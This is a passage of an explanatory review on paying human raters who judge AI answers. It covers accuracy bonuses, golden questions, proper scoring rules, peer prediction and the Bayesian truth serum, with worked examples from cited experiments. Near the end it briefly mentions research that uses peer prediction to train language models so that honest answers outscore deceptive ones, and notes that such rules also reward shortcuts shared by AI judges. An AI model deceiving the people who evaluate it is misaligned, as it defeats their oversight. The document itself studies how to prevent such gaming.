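fee × chance of keeping the fee + bonus × chance of winning the bonus − cost of the effort

Workers guess how likely they are to be paid, and they expect better work to improve their chances. Suppose a worker thinks the risk of rejection is 20% for skimming and 5% for reading carefully. Careful reading then raises the worker's expected pay by 7.5 cents if the fee is 50 cents, and by 22.5 cents if it is $1.50. A worker who would want at least 15 cents for the extra effort will read carefully only for the higher fee. But if the fee is guaranteed, careful reading adds nothing to expected pay, however high the fee is. A raise should therefore improve AI raters' work most when they believe that someone checks it and can reject it.

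Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in earlier experiments had less reason to fear having their work rejected, because the tasks were easy or the instructions made clear what buyers would accept. Another difference, which may matter just as much, is that Ho and colleagues let each person do the task only once, so nobody could earn more by rushing on to the next article.

Gratitude is another possible explanation, since the proofreaders learned about the extra dollar only after accepting the job. Gilchrist and colleagues had found such an effect on oDesk, a marketplace for longer jobs. People hired at $3 an hour and then given $4 did better than people promised either wage from the start. Ho and colleagues tested this explanation by asking workers whether the images in each of twenty pairs were identical. They recruited everyone for 5 cents before randomly assigning them to different offers,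 so that the better offers could not attract different people. A surprise dollar worked no better than a dollar announced in advance, and a dollar for getting 80% of the pairs right worked better than both. However, this job took about nine minutes and the oDesk job took three hours, so gratitude might still matter in longer jobs.

### How big a bonus, and for what?

Ho and colleagues offered bonuses of up to a dollar on a 50-cent proofreading job. A 5-cent bonus had no visible effect, but across all the bonuses, each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. Most of the gain came before the bonus reached its maximum. Gneezy and Rustichini found that tiny payments harmed students' performance, but the proofreaders showed no clear sign of this, perhaps because they were already working for money.

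Workers did about equally well whether the bonus required them to find 25% or 75% of the typos that others found. A target of 100% gave no clear improvement over having no bonus, possibly because some workers decided they could not reach it and gave up.

One target seems to have backfired. Some workers could earn the dollar by finding at least five typos. The article had 20, so this was about the same requirement as 25%, but these workers found 1.9 fewer typos than the 25% group and roughly 0.8 fewer than people with no bonus. Workers didn't know how many typos there were, so only those told to find five knew when they had found enough to earn the bonus. If a company publishes a minimum score for its raters, many of them may aim for the minimum.

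The size of the bonus helps explain some earlier failures. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes, four of which tied pay to performance. Ho and colleagues note that these four offered only 3 cents on top of 30, and that three made no significant difference. The fourth, which penalised workers for disagreeing with others, improved accuracy, so even a few cents can sometimes matter. Workers also did better when their pay depended on predicting their peers' answers. This is awkward for preference comparisons, because developers usually want each rater's own opinion rather than a prediction of what others will say.

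Harris (2011) ran the early experiment most similar to judging AI output. Workers assessed the relevance of résumés, which takes reading and some discretion. When their pay depended on accuracy, they spent longer on the task and judged better.

### When trying harder makes no difference

Ho and colleagues then tried the same kind of bonus on two other tasks, copying out handwriting and transcribing short clips of heavily accented speech. The bonus had no clear effect on either.

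| Task | Each extra minute of work went with | Effect of a $1 bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 0.42 more typos found | 1.3 more typos found, out of 20 |
| Comparing images | 0.17 more correct pairs, out of 20 | Better than every flat payment |
| Copying handwriting | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Transcribing accented speech | No clear gain | No clear gain |

The bonus worked on the two tasks where people who spent more time did better work. The idea that bonuses help when effort improves results comes from the economists Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, whose 1999 review of 74 papers found that pay for performance helped most on tasks such as memorising, clerical work and solving problems.

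The bonus seems to have failed in the other two tasks for opposite reasons. Workers copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly without a bonus, which left little to improve. On the harder of the two handwriting samples, the bonus may have raised accuracy slightly, from 92.3% to 93.5%. In the speech task, workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, but they apparently couldn't make out the rest, even when offered a dollar bonus.

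Ho and colleagues recommend that, before offering a bonus, a buyer run a small pilot at a flat rate and plot each worker's time against the quality of their work. If slower workers do no better, a bonus will probably be wasted. The test is cheap, but it shows only a correlation. Conscientious people may be both slower and better at spelling, in which case paying careless people to slow down would improve their work less than the plot suggests. The general rule also rests on only four tasks.

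### Raising and cutting the bonus

Yin and colleagues studied the effect of changing a bonus partway through a session. Each worker did two tasks in a row, either clicking a moving target for three minutes or finding five differences between two pictures. Every task paid 1 cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for reaching a set standard.

When the bonus stayed the same for both tasks, its size made no difference. Everyone worked for a bonus, so this result doesn't show whether offering one is better than offering none. Even the smallest bonus was four times the basic fee, and it may already have led people to work as hard as they were willing to.

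Changing the bonus between tasks did affect performance. Yin and colleagues compared how much workers' performance changed from the first task to the second, using workers who had a 4-cent bonus for both as the baseline. Relative to that baseline, workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 gained 49 clicks or 0.30 differences, and those whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 lost 36 clicks or 0.62 differences. Both groups seem to have judged the second bonus by the first, as anchoring would predict.

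The experiment probably exaggerates how strongly raters react to changes in pay. Yin and colleagues announced each bonus just before the task and excluded anyone who could not say afterwards whether it had risen or fallen. Raters who barely notice a change in their pay would presumably react less. A company can't raise its rates forever, so the practical lesson is mostly about pay cuts. A generous introductory bonus may leave raters less careful once it ends than if they had never received it.

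### Clear rules compared with extra money

A company with money to spend on quality could spend it on instructions instead of pay. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) compared the two directly in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They recruited 307 people on Prolific to label each of 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for a wheelchair user.

One group was given a vague standard, that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help. A second group was given exact rules: no steps, no doorstep above 2 centimetres, and a handrail on every ramp. A third was given an incomplete version of those rules. Everyone received £4.50, and half the people in each group could earn another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

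People with the full rules labelled 85.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the vague standard. The bonus raised accuracy much less, from 78.2% to 80.1%. People who had both the full rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at 86.7%.

The bonus seems to have produced a gain of about two points among people with the full rules and not much less among people without them. The effect was statistically significant only among those with the rules, but with about fifty people in each group, a gain of that size can easily be significant in one group and not in another. The difference in significance is therefore not good evidence that money works only when people know what to do.

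The bonus was an expensive way to gain those two points. Someone who is right 80% of the time has about a 68% chance of getting at least eight out of ten, so the bonus would cost around £2 per person. That buys two more correct labels in a hundred, at about £1 each, when an ordinary label cost 4.5 pence. The full rules produced nearly eleven more correct labels in a hundred than the vague standard. They made people about 15% slower and must have taken some time to write, but a company writes them only once.

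The comparison overstates the benefit of the rules because the researchers used the same rules to decide which labels were correct. Someone given the vague standard might reasonably accept a gentle ramp without a handrail, and the researchers would count that label as wrong. Part of the gain therefore came from telling people the researchers' definition, and only part from helping them see the entrance more accurately.

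Some AI evaluations need raters to apply the developer's rules, such as a policy on medical advice. But if the aim is to learn which answers people prefer, a rule such as "choose the shorter answer when both are correct" would raise raters' accuracy against the answer key by replacing their preferences with the developer's.

### Why skimming pays

Many raters earn a fixed amount per item. James notes that these flat rates leave slower, more careful raters with very low hourly earnings. Suppose a company pays 50 cents per comparison. A careful rater who spends three minutes on each earns $10 an hour and is right 90% of the time, while a skimmer who spends one minute on each earns $30 an hour and is right 70% of the time.

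| Per hour | Careful rater | Skimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 20 | 60 |
| Correct | 18 | 42 |
| Wrong | 2 | 18 |
| Earnings | $10 | $30 |

If there is always another comparison to do, a bonus for each correct answer widens the pay gap between the skimmer and the careful rater, because the skimmer also gets more answers right per hour. With a $1 bonus, the careful rater earns $28 an hour and the skimmer earns $72. A larger bonus would widen the gap further.

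If each rater is limited to 100 comparisons, skimming saves time but doesn't let them complete more comparisons. Suppose a rater values their time at $15 an hour, and spending two more minutes reading raises their chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. Those two minutes are worth 50 cents to the rater, so reading carefully is worthwhile once the bonus exceeds $0.50 / 0.20, or $2.50 per correct answer.

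That would bring the cost of a careful comparison to about $2.75. For the same money, the company could buy five votes from raters who skim and take the majority, which would be right about 84% of the time if their mistakes were independent. It would take nine such votes, at $4.50, to match one careful rater, and even nine may not be enough if the skimmers all favour the longer answer.

An accuracy threshold makes the bonus much cheaper. Suppose the company pays extra for every comparison, right or wrong, but only to raters whose overall accuracy is above 80%, so the skimmer gets nothing extra. Careful reading then pays better than skimming if the extra payment is just over $1 per comparison when comparisons are unlimited, or just over 50 cents when their number is fixed. This assumes that the company knows each rater's accuracy, which in practice it has to estimate from a limited number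 of golden questions.

The proofreading experiment used the cheapest of these arrangements, with a single article and a bonus for passing a threshold. An experiment at Amazon came closer to the most expensive. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph and let them do as many photographs as they liked. The researchers scored the work on each photograph by how closely the boxes matched the correct ones, with zero for a missed face.

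In a study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, workers labelled faces in photographs. Those paid a flat fee, which was higher for crowded photographs, scored 73.7 on average. Those paid a few cents up front and then 4 cents for each face they labelled correctly scored only 59.5. A third group, whose fee was based on the exact number of faces, scored 69.1. The researchers think the bonus failed because workers did not want to put in effort for money that might never come. Each offer went to a separate pool of workers, and only 24 people worked for the flat fee, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

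The bonus had not helped, but showing workers the correct answer after every few photographs raised the average to 75.5. Adding a bonus for good scores did no better than adding a warning about bad ones. The best version, which averaged 79.3, showed a running score, paid bonuses for different levels of accuracy, and blocked people who repeatedly failed. It changed several things at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Some workers also left when they met the checks. If they were the careless ones, the average would have risen even if nobody had become more careful.

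A company can avoid the piece rate by paying for time, one of the options researchers tried in a planet-finding study. James also recommends hourly pay, with the rate based on how long the work really takes. This removes the raters' own reason to rush, but Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that a data vendor with hourly staff may still set productivity quotas to keep its prices down. Raters then face much the same pressure as before, except that a careful one risks missing the quota instead of losing income.

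### Which judgments of AI improve with effort?

Direct evidence on how pay affects people's comparisons of AI answers is hard to find. James's 2026 review of the effects of pay and time pressure on annotation, which draws on studies from 2008 to 2024, describes no experiment that varied pay for such comparisons. The review's finding that tight deadlines push annotators towards superficial judgments suggests that effort matters. Superficial judgments can increase agreement, since hurried people may all use the same shortcut.

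*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three types of question. An objective question has one right answer, a purely subjective question has no wrong answers, and a partly subjective question has several acceptable answers and at least one wrong one. The survey's example of a partly subjective question is whether a photograph shows someone in fashionable clothes. People can disagree about fashion, but nobody should say yes if the photograph has no person in it.

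Most preference comparisons are probably partly subjective. Two raters may reasonably differ over whether a chatbot should be brisk or chatty, and paying them more won't change their minds. But if one answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, a rater who looks it up will catch an error that a skimmer would miss. The more a comparison depends on errors that a patient reader can find, the more it resembles proofreading. More effort should improve raters' judgments when they have to check a sum, run a piece of code or compare a summary with the original document.

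Other comparisons are more like the handwriting or the accented speech. Almost everyone gets the comparison right when one answer is nonsense. If the better answer depends on specialist knowledge, an ordinary rater may read both answers repeatedly and still have to guess. Effort might still help if the rater is allowed to search for the facts, so whether a bonus works could depend on the company's rules about outside sources.

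According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, Yin and Chen found that money improved the work of moderately engaged workers but had little effect on those who were very engaged or very unengaged.

Developers could measure how much raters' effort affects their accuracy by adapting the pilot that Ho and colleagues recommend. They would pay a flat rate for comparisons where the better response is already known, including some where one response contains a planted error. They should compare different raters on the same pairs, because difficult pairs take longer and also produce more mistakes, which could make slow reading look harmful. Randomly assigning some raters a longer minimum reading time would be even better, because it would show whether the time itself improves accuracy.

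The company could also use the result to calculate how large the bonus must be. In the example with a fixed number of comparisons, two more minutes of reading raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the bonus had to exceed $2.50 per correct answer. If the same two minutes added only 5 points, the bonus would have to exceed $10, and the company would almost certainly do better to rewrite the instructions.

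## How can honest judgment be rewarded when most answers cannot be checked?

A bonus for accuracy requires an answer key. The proofreading experiment had one because the researchers had planted the typos. A company that collects a million preference comparisons has right answers for very few of them, and some comparisons have no right answer. The company can still tie pay to quality by checking a small sample of each rater's work, paying raters when their stated confidence turns out to be justified, or scoring raters against one another.

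### Checking a sample

Crowdsourcing platforms mostly rely on golden questions. According to Jin and colleagues, workers typically pass a quiz before they start and then meet hidden golden questions during the job. When someone fails, the platform usually discards all of that person's answers and has other workers redo the items, which takes time and money. The quiz alone is not enough. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, credit David Evans of Udacity, an online education company, with pointing out that students who grade each other's homework may do their best on a screening test and relax once they have passed it.

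Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse hidden checks as a contract. The company checks n items, estimates from them how careful the rater is, and pays as follows:

pay = base fee + bonus, if the estimate reaches the pass mark
pay = base fee, if it does not

The rater knows this rule and chooses how careful to be, weighing the expected benefit of the pay against the effort. The model assumes that raters dislike risk, that each extra bit of care takes more effort than the last, and that raters can adjust their care by small degrees.

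Liu and colleagues compare this company with an imaginary one that can see how careful the rater is and pay for exactly the level it wants. The real company does worse because even a careful rater sometimes fails through bad luck, and people who dislike risk want extra pay for accepting that chance. If raters didn't mind risk, a single golden question would be enough. With n golden questions and a well-chosen pass mark and bonus, the real company's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and no pass-fail bonus can guarantee a faster rate. Going from 25 golden questions to 100 cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.4.

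Ordinary hypothesis testing improves far more quickly as the sample grows. If an inspector who samples 25 bolts from a batch has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, sampling 100 would lower it to roughly 0.01%. But raters, unlike bolts, can change their behaviour in response to checks. Suppose the pass mark is 80% correct. With 25 golden questions, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, and relaxing to 85% accuracy lowers that chance to 84%. With 100 golden questions, the same relaxation lowers it only from nearly 100% to 93%, and with 400 it barely changes the chance at all. More golden questions therefore make it safer for raters to relax towards the pass mark. The company can raise the mark to compensate, but raters will still settle a little above it, where luck decides some of the results.

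Paying in proportion to the score works better in theory. The loss then shrinks as 1/n, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Humans Help LLMs* that no other contract can beat that rate. Ipeirotis (2011) had argued for the same policy on practical grounds in a talk on crowd work, saying that a pass mark gives good workers no reason to exceed it and gets rid of decent workers who fall just short. The proofreaders who stopped caring after five typos are an example of the first problem. According to the golden-question paper, one advantage of a pass mark is that it gives the company clearer control over how careful raters will be.

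The slow rate for pass-fail bonuses also depends on the assumption that raters can vary their effort in small steps. Frick and colleagues showed in 2023 that when people can choose only among a few levels of effort, a pass-fail bonus closes the gap exponentially fast and no other scheme does better. The assumption of small steps seems more realistic, because a rater can easily read four comparisons out of five instead of all or none.

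Both models depend on the company finding items with known answers, which is hard for preference comparisons. Suppose careful people split 80 to 20 on a typical pair. A rater who reads everything will then agree with an equally careful expert 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while one who reads four pairs out of five and guesses the rest will agree 64.4% of the time. Telling these two raters apart takes many checks. For three of the four preference datasets that *How Humans Help LLMs* examines, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 items per rater to keep the error rate reasonably low. If each rater produces 1,000 comparisons a week, a company that could pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the rating instead.

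Golden questions should therefore have clear answers and look like the rest of the work, so that raters can't save their effort for them. Liu, Cai and colleagues find candidates by running a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keeping the pairs with the most certain predictions. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. They suggest that human experts then filter the candidates and that a company use between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. However, a rater who skims may get clear-cut pairs right and still miss a subtle error elsewhere.

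The same paper reports an experiment in which 90 people on Prolific each chose the safer answer in nine pairs of chatbot answers. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base fee. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

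| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if passed | Accuracy if failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden questions were better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones, although in groups this small the four-point difference between the gaps could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hidden questions also influenced people's behaviour more strongly, but the experiment can't show that because everyone was offered the same bonus. Testing whether golden questions make raters more careful, rather than just help the company identify those who already are, would require a group without a bonus.

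### Paying for stated confidence

A proper scoring rule pays a rater for a probability instead of a bare answer. The rater might say claim A is 70% likely to be true, and the payment depends on whether it is. Course notes from the University of Washington define a rule as strictly proper if a person does better by reporting their true belief, whatever it is, than by reporting anything else.

The most obvious payment rule encourages raters to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose a rater who reports probability q that a claim is true receives q dollars if it is true and 1 − q dollars if it is false. A rater who is 70% sure the claim is true can expect 58 cents for reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) but 70 cents for reporting 100%.

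The quadratic rule removes that temptation by penalising large errors much more than small ones:

pay = 1 − (1 − q)², if the claim is true
pay = 1 − q², if the claim is false

If the rater's real belief is p, the expected payment works out as

expected pay = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The report q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p and lowers the expected payment otherwise. A rater who is 70% sure expects 79 cents for honestly reporting 70%, 75 cents for reporting 50%, and 70 cents for reporting 100%.

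The middle term rewards raters for knowing more. Raters who have no idea and report 50% get 75 cents. Research that takes a rater from 70% sure to 90% sure raises the expected payment from 79 cents to 91, so it is worth 12 cents. The rule does much less to encourage precision, because a rater who is 70% sure but reports 80% loses only a penny on average. It also assumes that raters care only about their average earnings. Those who dislike risk may report something closer to 50%, which pays 75 cents whatever the truth is.

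The company does not have to check every claim. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment rules, notes that a proper rule stays proper if each report has only some chance of being scored. A company could let raters judge a thousand claims and then have experts investigate a random fifty. It would have to pay twenty times as much for each checked claim to keep the incentive the same, but there would be no golden questions for raters to spot, since even the company wouldn't know in advance which claims it would check.

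This arrangement suits fact-checking and debates on settled questions, but not comparing a chatty answer with a brisk one, because no later discovery will show which one a person should have preferred.

Lehmann describes a test of scoring rules by Karger and colleagues (2021), who gave ten forecasting questions to 1,284 people on Prolific. One group had no incentive to be accurate, another earned more for accurate forecasts under a proper scoring rule, and a third earned more for predicting what a team of proven forecasters would say. Both kinds of bonus made the forecasts significantly more accurate. People paid for predicting the experts did almost as well as those paid for predicting events, and they spent as much time and looked up as many sources. This is encouraging for cases where the truth won't be known in time, but the participants probably assumed that the expert team knew more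 than they did, and ordinary raters have less reason to assume that about each other.

### Paying raters for matching one another

Even when a company can't check raters' judgments, it can compare them. Suppose raters mark chatbot answers as A (acceptable) or B (unacceptable), A is the correct mark for 80% of the answers, and honest raters who read carefully are right 80% of the time. The company could award each rater one point whenever two raters give the same answer the same mark. Two honest raters would both be right on 64% of answers and both wrong on 4%, so each would average 0.68 points per answer, while raters who all marked A without reading would get 1 point per answer.

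When raters are paid for matching each other, careful reading may earn them nothing extra, even if the other raters are honest. Suppose "A" is the right answer 80% of the time and careful raters are right 80% of the time. They then say "A" 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so a rater who always says "A" matches them 68% of the time. That earns exactly as much as reading carefully and takes no effort.

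Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, fixes part of this by scoring each mark on how well it predicts another rater's mark. In the example, a rater who honestly marks an answer "A" should expect another honest rater to mark it "A" 76% of the time, while a rater who honestly marks it "B" should expect an "A" only 50% of the time. The company treats each mark as if the rater had stated the corresponding probability, and uses the quadratic rule to score that probability against the other rater's mark. A rater who thinks an answer is unacceptable then gets 0.75 for marking it "B" and expects only 0.68 for marking it "A". Honesty is now an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being dishonest when the others are honest.

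Some other equilibria pay better than honesty. Honest raters average 0.80 under this rule, while raters who all say "A" get 0.94. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that any proper scoring rule can be turned into a peer-prediction rule, but that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium. The company also has to know in advance how often A is right and how accurate its raters are to calculate the 76% and the 50%.

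Dasgupta and Ghosh solved both problems for questions with two possible answers. Their rule compares two raters on an item they share and also on unrelated items, where each rater judged something different:

pay = agreement on the shared item − agreement expected from their marks on unrelated items

Honest raters in the example agree on a shared item 68% of the time. They agree on unrelated items 56.5% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²), only because both often say "A". They earn the difference, 0.115. Raters who always say "A" agree every time on both shared and unrelated items, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who toss a coin also earn zero on average, even if the coin comes up "A" as often as honest raters say it. Cohen's kappa subtracts chance agreement in the same way.

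| What raters do | Pay for matching | Peer prediction with the quadratic rule | Matching minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads and reports honestly | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.115 |
| Everyone says "A" | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| One rater always says "A", the rest are honest | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Everyone approves long answers only, and half are long | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone makes an effort and reports honestly, nobody gains by doing otherwise, and that no other equilibrium pays more. If there is even a small chance that a trustworthy rater has judged each item, honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The company doesn't need to know how accurate anyone is, but it does need raters who judge several items each, don't know whom they will be compared with, and do no better than guessing when they make no effort.

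That last assumption is doubtful for AI answers, as the bottom row of the table shows. Raters who approve every long answer and reject every short one agree perfectly on shared items and only half the time on unrelated ones. They earn 0.5 per item, more than four times as much as honest readers. Like kappa, the rule can't detect a shared shortcut. Real raters already lean towards longer answers, so they could adopt this shortcut without coordinating.

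Payments must also be large enough to make careful reading worthwhile. Suppose careful reading takes an extra minute that a rater values at 25 cents. An honest rater earns 0.115 points more than one who guesses, so each point must be worth at least $2.17. If the company uses one unrelated item from each rater to measure chance agreement, a careful rater's pay for a single item can range from minus $2.17 to plus $2.17. Adding a fixed sum to each payment would prevent negative payments but cost the company another $2.17 per item.

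The incentive is much weaker when problems are rare, as in a search for occasional dangerous answers. If 99% of answers are acceptable, honest raters earn only 0.007 points per item, so a point would have to be worth about $35 to pay for the same minute of reading.

### A Halloween game

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Mechanical Turk workers played a game based on a story about children who visit a house on Halloween. One type of house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and gummy bears otherwise, and another gives out M&M's 70% of the time. Each player secretly received one sweet from the same house and then told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player according to everyone's claims. The experiment had 1,988 players and 861 games, mostly of 20 rounds, and each player's bonus was their average payment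 per round.

| Payment per round | If all are honest | If all make the same claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, M&M's most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Matching pays the same for both | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Being the odd one out of four beats a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
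| Unanimous claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| Flat fee, playing alone | $0.90 | Does not apply | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier claims and learned quickly. When both sweets paid equally, they settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The rules in the third and fourth rows stopped players from all making the same claim, but they didn't report honestly instead. Over half the players under the third rule made claims almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do.

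The flat fee produced by far the most honesty, but the game's design favored it. Players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took no work, whereas a rater has to read two answers to form an honest opinion. People on the flat fee also played alone, so they had nobody to copy. The story made it clear that any claim was acceptable, which may have encouraged players under the other rules to treat lying as part of the game. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategy, and may work better when honesty takes more.

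An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022), which Lehmann reviews, tested a task where a good answer took effort. People guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the true one, and they could do an unpaid chore to draw a marble from that box as a clue. Those paid for guessing correctly did the most chores, those on a flat fee did the fewest, and those who effectively bet on how others would answer fell in between. Paying people by comparison with their peers can therefore get them to look for information, though less effectively than paying them for correct answers. The researchers explained the payments in full, so the experiment tested the effect of the payment rule itself rather than of a promise about it.

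Comparing chatbot answers is closer to the marble task than to the Halloween game, because forming an opinion takes work and most raters don't see one another's votes. The Halloween game is still a warning about what people do when they can see the same answer being rewarded repeatedly.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a rule for questions that have no right answer. Each person gives an opinion and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An opinion then scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

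score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 30% of raters prefer the brisk answer to the chatty one, but the average prediction was that 20% would. Choosing "brisk" scores ln(0.3 / 0.2), or +0.41. Choosing "chatty" scores ln(0.7 / 0.8), or −0.13, although most raters chose it. Raters earn further points for accurate predictions.

The rule relies on people treating their own taste as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who prefers brisk answers will tend to think that this preference is fairly common, perhaps shared by 30% of people. They will also expect people who prefer chatty answers to guess lower, which pulls down the average prediction. So they expect "brisk" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average prediction. Prelec proves that honesty gives the best expected score even to people who believe they are in the minority.

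The proof holds only if the group is large, its members started with the same beliefs, and the other members answer honestly. Lehmann reports that people in real surveys often start with very different beliefs. A company may collect only a few votes on each comparison, far too few to measure the share of raters who chose each answer. Later researchers devised a version for as few as three people, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that raters earn the maximum if they all blindly give the same answer.

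Few people could work out the truth serum's payments for themselves, so most experimenters have told participants that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", since it would work equally well without an actual payment rule as long as people believed the claim. The method does seem to work. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying for each recognised name led people to claim more invented names, but telling them that honesty would earn the most removed nearly all of that increase. In another experiment, people gave 44% of their earnings to charity when the money was real but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. With the same assurance about honesty, the hypothetical figure dropped to 47%.

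In one version, Weaver and Prelec gave no assurance and only showed people their scores after each question. People claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on, which is weak evidence that people can learn to be honest from the scores alone. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found that the assurance made no difference to people's answers about their health, well-being and language knowledge, presumably because few people had a reason to lie.

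Most of these experiments measure candour. They show that people exaggerate less, which is useful if raters are tempted to please the client, but they give little evidence of whether people would read two long answers more carefully. A company that tells raters honesty pays best also takes a risk, because the truth serum guarantees this only if other people are honest too. Raters who discover this condition may stop believing the rest of their instructions.

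Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment comes closer to rating work, because their workers analysed written content. One of the schemes used a description of the truth serum. Accuracy varied greatly with the difficulty of the question. The workers who did better when their pay depended on their peers' answers may have looked at the material again because the instructions made them think about how others would respond. If so, the benefit comes as much from the instructions as from the payment formula, and a simpler formula might be enough.

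Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, dropped the formulas. They had 1,135 Mechanical Turk workers label the main emotion in each of ten tweets, choosing from 20 emotions, "no emotion" and "other". Everyone earned 50 cents and could get a 10-cent bonus, which the researchers described in one of six ways. To qualify, answers had to show extra effort, satisfy experts, satisfy professors, agree with other workers, be "more surprisingly common" than predicted, or agree with other workers while being novel.

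On easy tweets, the wording made no difference. On sarcastic or confusing ones, workers who had to be both "agreeing and novel" agreed with their peers significantly more than any other group. They also had the most correct labels, but clearly beat only the workers asked for extra effort. "Surprisingly common" describes much the same idea as "agreeing and novel" but didn't work as well, so the exact words matter. The measure of correctness is weak because Madjiheurem and colleagues counted a label as correct if it was popular among the same workers. A bonus for agreement could therefore raise the score without anyone understanding the tweets better.

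Lehmann concludes that the evidence for all these rules is too thin to recommend them for science, policy or business, and blames much of the problem on their complexity. Complexity should matter less when the raters are machines, because training can adjust a model to whatever a rule rewards, whether or not the model understands it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on tasks that lack reliable supervision, so that honest and informative answers score higher than deceptive ones. But the rule also rewards any shortcut that several models share, and AI judges' errors are often strongly correlated.

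### Raters who see something different

A rule that rewards agreement can penalise the most knowledgeable raters. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises a picture of an Iberian lynx. If they earn points only for matching a stranger's label, as in the ESP Game, they are more likely to score by writing just "lynx". Similarly, if most raters won't look up a court case that a chatbot has invented, a rater who notices the invention does better by not reporting it, and the company misses an error it needed to know about.

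People with unusual tastes have a similar problem, and subtracting chance agreement doesn't solve it. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer the chatty answer and 20% always prefer the brisk one, and the chatty answer appears first in half of the pairs. A rater who prefers brisk answers and votes honestly agrees with a randomly chosen rater 20% of the time on shared pairs and 50% on unrelated ones, which earns −0.3 per pair. Pretending to prefer chatty answers earns +0.3. The rule would pay these raters to misreport their views, and everyone would appear to prefer chatty answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh designed the rule for questions that have a true answer, and they don't claim that it solves this problem.

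The truth serum works better for raters in the minority. If everyone correctly predicts that 20% of people will choose "brisk", that answer scores ln(0.2 / 0.2), or zero, the same as "chatty". A rater who prefers "brisk" loses nothing by saying so, and gains if others have underestimated how many people will choose it. Another option, the square root agreement rule, pays more for matching on a rare answer than on a popular one. It still requires a match, so it offers little to the only rater who checked the court case.

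*How Humans Help LLMs* avoids the problem by comparing raters with themselves. The company slips some pairs in twice and counts how often a rater gives the same answer both times. Suppose a rater who reads carefully repeats the first answer 95% of the time, and one who guesses repeats it 50% of the time. A rater who reads four pairs out of five and guesses on the fifth will then repeat the first answer 86% of the time. That is nine points below a fully careful rater, compared with a gap of less than four when an expert did the checking, so the company needs far fewer checks.

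Checking whether raters make the same choice twice catches random guessing but little else. A rater will be perfectly consistent if they always pick the longer answer, always pick the first answer when the order is fixed, or keep a record of their earlier choices. Swapping the order on the second showing would catch raters who always pick the first answer, but not those who always pick the longer one. To catch the latter, the company needs golden questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse, and a bonus that depends on both consistency and performance on these questions.

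## Do volunteers judge more carefully than paid workers?

Companies design payment rules for raters who might not otherwise care whether their answers are right. People who search for planets as a hobby already care, so they might work more carefully than people paid a few cents for the same work. Researchers have tested this with planets and photographs, but direct comparisons on AI answers are hard to find.

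### Looking for planets

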